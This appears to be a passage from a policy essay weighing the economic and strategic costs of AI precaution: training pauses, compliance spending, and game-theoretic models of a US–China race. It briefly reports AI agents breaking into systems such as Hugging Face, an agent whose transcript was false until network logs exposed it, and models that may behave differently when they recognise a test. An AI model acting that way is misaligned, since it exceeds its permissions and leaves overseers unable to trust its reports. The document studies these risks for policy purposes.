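Testing in real use avoids part of this problem because the model has no artificial test to recognise, but small trials can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of its hacking-test runs. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including a break-in, and a regulator would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A model that misbehaves only in a situation that has not yet arisen would pass a trial of any size.

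Regulators can put more trust in evidence that does not depend on the model behaving naturally. Training records can show whether a developer rewarded cheating. Network logs can show what an agent did even if its transcript is false, and they exposed the UK institute's agent. This evidence also has gaps, especially for a model that has not yet done anything wrong. If regulators cannot get such evidence and the possible harm is irreversible, more clean test results are a poor reason to keep waiting.

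## What precaution costs the economy

In the break-even test, *K* is the total cost of a precaution, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. *K* is hard to measure because much of it is the lost value of products nobody launches and companies nobody founds. *K* also depends on what the state restricts. A rule that stops banks and hospitals from using existing models imposes costs on them immediately, while a rule that stops a developer from training a more capable model costs users nothing at first.

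### The price of a delay

Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States'. Each year of progress then raises annual output by $300 billion. If a government delays that progress by six months, output will be about $150 billion a year lower until the economy makes up the lost growth. A gap that lasts two years costs around $300 billion in total, and one that never closes costs $150 billion every year.

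Economists disagree about the one percentage point. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated a total gain of less than 0.7% over a decade. The same six-month delay would cost about $225 billion a year by the bank's estimate and about $10 billion by Acemoglu's. His estimate depended on the limited set of tasks that AI could then do profitably, so it may now be too low.

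A lasting loss of $150 billion a year is 0.5% of output. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, accepting that loss for twenty years is worthwhile if the risk is at least about 0.9% and the delay removes a tenth of it. But the delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the six months to make the next model safer.

### When only frontier training stops

The $150 billion figure applies only if the government delays every benefit of AI. A halt to frontier training leaves existing models in use, and most businesses still have a lot to gain from them. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

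If three-quarters of AI's contribution to growth came from wider and better use of existing models, a six-month halt to training would cost about $38 billion a year instead of $150 billion. That share is only an assumption, and it may be too high. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, so customers clearly want the newest models. But this figure overstates what they would lose without those models, because a customer who switches to a slightly better model moves all of their spending but gains only the improvement.

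Slow adoption may also postpone the loss without reducing it. If companies always take two years to make good use of a new model, a six-month halt will still delay the gain in output by six months, but the loss will begin two years from now. The loss shrinks only if something other than the models is holding companies back, such as untrained staff, messy records or a lack of trust, and they use the halt to catch up. Deloitte's finding on governance suggests that such obstacles are common, so a short halt would probably cost little. A halt of several years would cost much more per month, because companies would eventually run out of ways to get more from the old models.

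Developers can recover some of the time lost to a halt by continuing small experiments during it and then training the next model with better methods and more chips. This lowers the economic cost, but it also means safety researchers gain less extra time than the full length of the halt.

### What pauses cost Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Anthropic has delayed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is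 moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company says it will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

One cost of such a delay is computing power that the company has to pay for anyway. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the price of one of these agreements, with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. At that rate, six weeks costs about $4.3 billion. Most of the computing power could still be used during the delay, because the same chips can serve customers or run safety experiments.

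Lost sales could matter more. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If a six-week delay pushed all of this growth back by six weeks, it would cut revenue by about 16%, or $2.7 billion in a quarter of that size. This is a high estimate, since it assumes growth comes entirely from new models. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford the loss.

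Anthropic may worry more about its competitive position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned prospective investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

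Shareholders didn't seem alarmed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The blog's main complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it decides when to resume. The criticism is fair, and it limits what we can learn about cost from the episode. The company released its new products on schedule, and pretraining in November would not have produced anything to sell for some time.

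Anthropic's earlier delay of its Mythos model is more informative. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months for safety reasons. He thinks this probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Yet its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, even though the public had no access to Mythos for most of that quarter. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the delay clearly did not do severe damage to the business. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions were costly but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

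After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its sales growth still accelerated in the third quarter, with a surge after it launched GPT-6 in September. But at the end of November, annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, an explanation also found in the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Outsiders could therefore see damage from a disappointing model within two months, but none from the pause. They can't tell, however,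 whether the extra safety work contributed to the model's weakness.

A company's loss is also a poor measure of the economy's loss. If Anthropic pauses and its customers move to OpenAI, Anthropic loses the revenue, but the customers lose only the difference in quality. That difference can be small, since the research institute Epoch AI estimates that even freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If every company pauses, none falls behind the others, but customers have no better model to switch to.

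### Compliance spending

The best-known estimate of the cost of the EU's AI Act comes from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF. In 2021 the center estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also calculated that a small company using a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, could pay up to €400,000.

The Centre for European Policy Studies, the Brussels think tank that produced the underlying numbers for the European Commission, disputed this use of them. Its highest estimate, an extra 17% on the cost of a system, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that had none of the required controls already. It expected about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. Much of the €400,000 would pay for quality management, which many companies already have. The Commission itself estimated that a system costing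 €170,000 would require €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that compliance, or 5% to 9% of the price in total.

The critics' total seems too high, but the Commission's figures may be too low for a small company with no compliance systems in place. Both estimates date from before the Act covered general-purpose models. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the original proposal never mentioned large language models in more than 100 pages. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so there is little actual spending to compare with the forecasts.

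Cost estimates for American state laws also depend heavily on whom a law covers. California's privacy agency first expected its rules on automated decisions to cost businesses $834 million in the first year, but lowered its estimate to $143 million after narrowing the rules in 2025. Most of the businesses originally covered no longer had to comply, which saved them money but left people affected by their decisions less protected.

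California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If a developer hired 100 people at $500,000 each to do this work, it would spend $50 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. For companies of this size, the paperwork costs little compared with having to hold back a model.

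### New entrants, open models and investment

Fixed costs burden small companies much more than large ones. A $10 million compliance programme would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, but a tiny share of Anthropic's. The clearest measurement comes from the EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the economists concluded that users lost valuable ones too.

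Critics suspect large AI companies of wanting this result. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of frightening the public so that it can write rules that suit it. A draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, which gave critics something new to cite. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

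AI development is concentrated in a few large companies even without much regulation. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) attributes this to the cost of computing power, competition for data and the shortage of skilled people. Small companies that needed all three soon allied with giants such as Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Starting a frontier developer already takes substantial resources, so safety rules for frontier training keep out few competitors. Rules for everyday products could exclude many more, unless legislators exempt small firms.

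Developers can't recall open models that people have downloaded, so a duty to recall models would amount to a ban on open ones. Such a ban would be costly. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yeni Şafak reports that one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Without this competition, users of closed models would probably pay more as well.

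Strict rules may also drive investors and researchers abroad. The column in Communications of the ACM says Europe's precautionary approach lost it talent to more open countries, and attributes American success to the permissive internet policy of the 1990s. The United States also had more venture capital and a large single market, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed. For the world economy, a laboratory's move from Paris to San Francisco is mostly a transfer, although France loses jobs and tax revenue. Whether a state also loses its position against its rivals is a separate question.

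### Defence and medicine

Delay does more harm when it keeps useful tools from people who protect others. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps companies fix them first. Withholding the model from everyone would deny defenders that help while rival developers and criminals kept improving their own tools.

Giving selected partners early access, as happened during the Mythos delay, can avoid much of this cost. The partners used the model to test and strengthen cyber defences, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The public gained access in June. Restricted access still leaves out most defenders, especially small organisations without the right contacts, and makes the partners attractive targets for thieves.

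Delaying even a small medical benefit is expensive. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented 1% of these deaths, a six-month delay would mean 300,000 more deaths. At $10 million per life, that loss would be $3 trillion, far more than the lost output in the growth example. Governments in poorer countries use much lower values per life.

The estimate assumes that delaying training by six months delays treatment by six months. That may be wrong, because new drugs go through years of trials. If there are already more promising drugs than doctors can test, a better model mostly adds to the number of drugs waiting for trials. But if the model can pick the right drug to test or shorten the trials, patients may wait the full six months longer for treatment.

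### What permission costs

A permissive policy also has economic costs. Accidents do direct damage, make customers cautious, and can lead legislators to impose far stricter rules than they would have written calmly. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did not cause it.

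Each developer has too little reason to be careful, because a company that spends an extra $1 billion on safety bears the whole expense, while its competitors share the benefit of the trust it preserves. If it cuts corners instead, it keeps the savings and its competitors share the backlash. Common safety rules can therefore be worthwhile even for the industry.

Accidents may also become harder to correct as companies use AI models to build new ones. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes Anthropic's warning that a model could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or repair. Fixing the original model would then not be enough, and businesses might also have to replace products they had built on its successors.

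Carvão disagrees with Bryan and Teodoridis about whether the market will produce safer systems by itself. Carvão thinks that containing catastrophic risks requires new inventions, and that regulation is needed to reward the research. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that companies already compete to make models more controllable, because customers want coding assistants that do as they ask. They also cite evidence that more complex models may be easier to align, so a limit on model size could block progress that safety needs. They generally prefer to hold developers liable afterwards, and would restrict them in advance only when the harms are specific, foreseeable and preventable.

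Competition rewards companies for control that customers can see, but much less for preventing rare failures inside a laboratory, which customers may never hear about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were better at useful work than earlier agents, so greater usefulness did not guarantee control. Liability helps with ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

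### The comparison with nuclear power

Both sides often cite nuclear power. Opponents of precaution say regulators stifled a clean source of energy, while supporters say accidents destroyed public trust.

Bryan and Teodoridis criticise US nuclear policy for favouring reactor designs that were already well advanced. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types, and nobody knew which would turn out best. The government encouraged construction by subsidising liability insurance but made it more expensive to develop designs at an earlier stage. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, went on to dominate the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to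 alternatives such as molten-salt reactors.

The history of nuclear power is a good argument against choosing a technology too early, but it does not show that looser safety standards would have made nuclear power cheap. For AI, it supports rules about results, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, over rules about a model's size or design. A mistaken rule about AI should also be easier to correct, if legislators are willing to revisit it, because AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades.

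Accidents can't explain the whole decline either. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 hardened public opposition and led to stricter rules. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became more expensive.

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan overreacted by shutting down its reactors, and electricity became more expensive. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. This is strong evidence that precaution can cause deaths. However, a more modest precaution, better protection against flooding, might have prevented both the accident and the shutdown.

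If AI follows the same pattern, part of the cost of strict regulation after an accident should count as a cost of permissive policy. The size of that part depends on whether early rules would have prevented the accident. If a country adopts expensive rules that fail to prevent one, it bears the cost of both the rules and the backlash.

### Jackson's case for managing accidents well

Governments often treat AI as a sprint to build the most capable system. Jackson adds a marathon, an image he borrows from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in which countries use the technology for years and accumulate its benefits. He expects recurring accidents, so he thinks the country that gains most will be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting losses from accidents. A country that loses the sprint could still gain the most by managing accidents better.

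He illustrates this with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower than the winner's. In the table's hypothetical figures, both countries gain 100 a year from AI, but the winner starts three years earlier.

| Winner's yearly accident costs | Runner-up's yearly accident costs | Yearly net gain, winner / runner-up | Time for the runner-up to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 90 / 90.5 | 540 years |
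| 90 | 85.5 | 10 / 14.5 | about 7 years |
| 102 | 96.9 | −2 / 3.1 | already ahead when it starts |

The argument is strong when accidents cancel most of the benefits but very weak when they are minor. Jackson acknowledges that the incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the organisations that caused them, which resembles the first row. In that situation, a three-year lead is worth far more than slightly better safety. His case becomes much stronger if accidents become more frequent or start to spread between companies and countries.

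The table also leaves out two advantages of coming second. A country that adopts AI later can learn from the winner's mistakes, and it doesn't have to recover the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies are investing in development. But both countries may suffer from accidents that began elsewhere. A country with little AI of its own could then suffer some of the harm without enjoying the benefits, so it would need protection even if it never competed to develop AI.

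Jackson finds that neither American nor Chinese strategy treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. He recommends measures that stop an incident from spreading and help people respond to it. Companies, local governments and national governments can all adopt them. Most of the measures concern how people use AI, so they are compatible with rapid development and don't require a halt to training.

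Such measures also have to save more than they cost. In the table, cutting accident costs by 5% saves 0.5 a year in the first row and 4.5 in the second, so a programme costing 2 a year would be worthwhile only in the second. In the worst of Jackson's four scenarios, which stops short of human extinction, accidents cost far more than AI brings in. He warns that a company or country unable to shield itself from those costs might not survive, so protection would be worth much more than the savings in the table.

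## What precaution costs a state against its rivals

A state can restrain its own AI developers but not those of its rivals. If it does so and a less careful rival takes the lead, the same technology may end up in worse hands. The think tank AEI made this argument after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes AEI's warning that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the technology company Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence and plans to invest more than $53 billion.

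The risk of losing to a rival is a good reason to race only if the rival is close enough that a delay would change who develops advanced AI first, and would keep going if the leader slowed down. The rival must also be less careful than the leader would be. A leader that drops safety testing to win can't claim to have kept the technology in safe hands. Finally, developing it first must bring a large and lasting gain, or *first-mover advantage*, that outweighs the extra danger of racing.

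### RAND's two-state model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, began the formal study of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Teams take more risks when they are more hostile to each other and, less obviously, when they know more about each other's progress.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, simplify the choice further. Two states are trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Each chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them will succeed. The winner gets *A*. The loser gets a smaller amount, *B*, because it can still adopt the technology later. Two states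 that make the same choice have equal chances, but a careful state facing an accelerating one wins with a probability of only *x*. If either state accelerates, both pay *c*, the average cost of the added danger. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a state gains on average by racing against a careful rival. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows each state's average result for one cost just below this dividing line and one just above it.

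| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are careful | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one races: the racer | 72 | 67 |
| Only one races: the careful state | 48 | 43 |
| Both race | 60 each | 55 each |

When *c* is 10, a state that races gets 72 instead of 70 if its rival is careful, and 60 instead of 48 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 60 each, although each would get 70 if both were careful, a situation game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

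When *c* is 15, a state no longer gains by racing against a careful rival, so two careful states have no reason to change course. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop, since a state that slowed down alone would get 43 instead of 55. The outcome depends on what each state expects of the other, and with these numbers a state should be careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be. The required confidence is 12 divided by *c*, so it falls to 50% if *c* is 24 and to 10% if *c* is 120.

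Governments make this choice repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues also describe a version in which the states choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Until then, they earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than racing in the meantime and if AGI is probably many rounds away. When *c* is 10 and racing alone gains a state 2, careful development has to earn only about 0.2 more per round to cancel that gain if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 2 more if the chance is 50%.

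Each state can also threaten to race permanently if the other ever cheats. The threat is strong while both have many beneficial rounds of cooperation to lose, and weak when AGI is close. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then break down just when the technology becomes most dangerous.

### If a careful winner is safer

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of their model's limits. It has only two states, and it assumes that both see the same risks and control their own companies. It leaves out the possibility that speed causes accidents, which then provoke a backlash that slows the racer. It also combines the gain from inventing AGI with the gain from using it widely, although the United States may be concentrating on the first and China on the second.

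The assumption about *c* matters more than any of these. In the model, both states suffer the full loss *c* as soon as one of them races, even if the careful one wins, and a second racer adds no danger. A state whose rival is racing therefore loses nothing by racing too, however large *c* is. That is hard to believe, because the system most likely to cause a catastrophe is the one that somebody finishes and uses.

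Suppose instead that both states suffer a loss of *c* only if the winner raced. With the same numbers, a lone racer wins 70% of the time, so it gets 82 − 0.7*c* on average and its careful rival gets 58 − 0.7*c*. If both race, each gets 70 − *c*. Mutual restraint is stable when *c* is above about 17. This threshold is higher than 12 because a lone racer sometimes loses to the careful state, and then there is no disaster. When *c* is above 40, being careful is best whatever the rival does, because even if the rival races, there is still a 30% chance that a safe system comes first.

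In this version, the claim that a state must race because its rival is racing holds only if racing adds little enough risk. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, ten times the value of winning, then *c* reaches 40 when racing adds four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Many people who put AI risk at around 10% would probably accept a figure like that, although their estimates cover all the danger from AI, not just what racing adds. A government that puts the added risk at half a percentage point would still race.

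The two governments may also disagree about *c*. If one puts it at 50 and the other at 10, then by their own estimates the first should be careful and the second should race. Persuading a rival that the danger is real can then be more useful than promising to match its restraint.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues also assume that the danger depends on whether the winner raced. In their model, states either race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. One state may be ahead, and the outcome depends partly on luck. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Their formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched states.

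| | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which the philosophers call Preemption. Above the higher threshold, both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two, in what they call Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to.

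A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, luck matters little, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states were equally careful. The leader should then pause, even against a racing rival, if the cost of a catastrophe is above about 1.4. The trailing state should keep racing until that cost reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So a large lead means the leader gives up less by being careful, but it gives the rival a stronger reason to be reckless.

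The model overstates the case for pausing because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause removed only half the risk but slowed development just as much, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8. The model's term for "technological uncertainty" is also misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds superintelligence, and greater uncertainty only makes luck matter more and speed matter less.

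The paper argues that states increasingly fear a catastrophe, and that this fear would bring a stable pause closer. Its evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, including an American executive order on AI safety that President Trump has since revoked. This is weak evidence about what the American and Chinese governments believe now. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Its mathematics is easy to check, though, and the thresholds follow from the assumptions.

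### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had earlier argued that the race is a problem of trust, and not a prisoner's dilemma. A simple calculation shows why. Imagine a state deciding whether to build superintelligence while its rival holds back. It gains *W* if the project succeeds and loses *D* if the project ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. Building is worthwhile only if

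*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is four times as bad as success is good, the state should build only if *p* is below 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5%. Above the limit, neither state wants to build as long as the other doesn't, and the fear of losing the race matters only to a state that expects its rival to build.

In RAND's model, by contrast, even two careful states still compete, and one will lose. A state can therefore improve its position by racing against a careful rival, which makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely. RAND's model fits slower, safer development better, and the simple calculation fits a complete halt.

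Both versions are a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is small and a problem of trust if it is large. So people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are assuming that the danger is small, often without saying so. They can't consistently tell the public both that AI might well kill everyone and that each country has to race regardless.

### The "suicide region"

The economist David Tan argues that even a large danger would not necessarily restrain the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers states that have nearly finished an AGI and must decide whether to release it. Suppose the prize is worth 30, release costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100. The state that releases first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −6. The other gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of disaster,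 so its expected payoff is −20. Each would rather lose 6 than 20, so each tries to be first, even though it expects to lose by releasing.

Raising the loss from the disaster to 1,000 changes the results to −186 and −200. Going first is still better by 14, because both states lose the same amount in the disaster, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states release a system despite an expected loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because fewer prizes are then large enough to justify the risk.

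The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state releases its system. Both would then get zero, which is better than −6, so a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because he assumes the race is already under way. Under that assumption, he is right that fear alone won't stop the race. His result is compatible with RAND's, since in both models restraint depends on what each state expects of the other. Systems in Tan's model also become safer with more research time, so two states that trusted each other would have a good reason to wait.

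Tan adds that a state may race because it considers itself the safer developer. If it thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, going first adds 10 to its expected payoff when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and adds 100 when the loss would be 1,000. The people most afraid of AI may therefore have the strongest motive to build it first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

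### Sabotage

A state that fears losing can also slow its rival down, for example by hacking its data centres. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but that each has reason to sabotage the other.

Suppose two countries each gain 10 if neither sabotages the other, and sabotage gives the saboteur 2 more and takes 5 from the victim. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each gets only 7. Root finds that the prospect of decisive new weapons, repeated encounters and possible pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

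The result about repetition is the opposite of RAND's earlier finding that repeated encounters could support restraint. Repetition helps if states can identify and punish cheating, but secret sabotage is hard to trace, so a state may punish the wrong country or retaliate for an accident.

Sabotage weakens the case for racing, because a state that races ahead gives its rivals more reason to attack than one that holds back, and it may lose its lead. But open threats of sabotage could also start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the defence analyst Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals'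 AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This approach also reduces the disadvantage of precaution, because a well-protected country loses less by coming second.

### How much first place is worth

All the models depend on how much the winner gains. Tan assumes that the losing state ends up with almost nothing because the winner would dominate it militarily and economically. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not let a country safely destroy another's nuclear weapons or stop every missile. The attacker could never rehearse such a complicated operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. Even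 a much richer and better-armed country then could not safely invade a nuclear power.

In the RAND example, raising the loser's share from 40 to 70 lowers the dividing value for *c* from 12 to 6. Fearon's argument is persuasive for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. It is less persuasive for countries without such weapons, and it doesn't rule out large economic losses.

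Leaders may also believe that being first is decisive when it isn't. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack because it fears that its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no such power is possible. So a government that talks up the advantage of being first to win funding at home may also frighten its rival into racing.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do and may misjudge them, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's case depends on openness, which is hard to maintain when each side thinks a few months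 could be decisive. Brundage seems closer to the truth, given that OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding what its agents had been doing.

### The size of the American lead

Recent estimates put the American lead at less than a year. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. The four-month gap between open and closed models also points to a short lead, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. Stanford University's AI Index found that the top American model's advantage on a site where users compare chatbots shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025.

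These figures are rough because they rely on published models, and American companies may have better unreleased ones, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. Developers can also train models to do well on public tests, which makes a weaker model look closer to the frontier than it is. The gap in computing power is wider. In Epoch's 2025 sample of the world's AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the capacity and China about 15%.

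The United States probably has a long enough lead over China for a few short safety delays, but not for an open-ended pause that China doesn't join. If China kept up its pace, a six-week halt to all American frontier training would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A six-month halt would leave one month, or put China two months ahead if the true gap were only four months.

A national rule makes better use of the American lead than a voluntary pause by one company, because it leaves the order among American companies unchanged and reduces only the lead over China. That lead may shrink by less than the length of the halt. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*, and American companies have accused Chinese competitors of copying their models this way. A follower that depends on the leader's models will slow down when the leader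 does. It may still catch up during the halt by copying models already on sale, but it would find it harder to get ahead.

A state may do better to save its lead for a later slowdown, because researchers can learn more about a dangerous ability from a model that almost has it. But waiting is risky if AI systems take over more of the work of designing their successors. Progress could then speed up so much that a state would lose as much ground in a six-week halt as it would in a year-long halt now. A government that planned to slow down at the last moment might then lose too much ground by doing so.

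### Chips and stolen models

Export controls are meant to preserve the US lead by denying China the most advanced AI chips. In the RAND example, caution reduces a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If controls put the United States so far ahead that caution reduced its chance of winning by only five points, racing would be worthwhile only when *c* was below 3, instead of 12. This is a good argument for combining strict domestic safety rules with strict export controls, although many people who support one oppose the other.

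The controls have gaps. Chinese companies have been able to use American chips in other countries' data centres, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to prevent this. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The US government also lets Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China under licence, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

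Controls also have strategic drawbacks. They encourage China to build its own chip industry, and by pushing it further behind, they may give it more reason to cut corners, as in the Subversion case. They are most useful if the United States uses the time gained to make its models safer. If American companies use it to race further ahead instead, nobody is safer, and China faces a stronger rival that it has more reason to sabotage.

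A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, because the rival then gets the better model that racing produced. In 2024, RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo described five levels of protection for weights. They expected the highest level, which would withstand attacks by the most capable states, to take years to develop.

Suppose a developer is seven months ahead and there is a 40% chance that a rival will steal its model and erase the lead. Its expected lead is 4.2 months. If it pauses for six weeks to improve security and cuts the chance of theft to 10%, its expected lead rises to about five months, even if the pause does nothing for alignment. Security is therefore the precaution that should appeal most to people who want to win the race, and it is one of the reasons Anthropic gave for delaying its training.

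### Checking that a rival keeps its word

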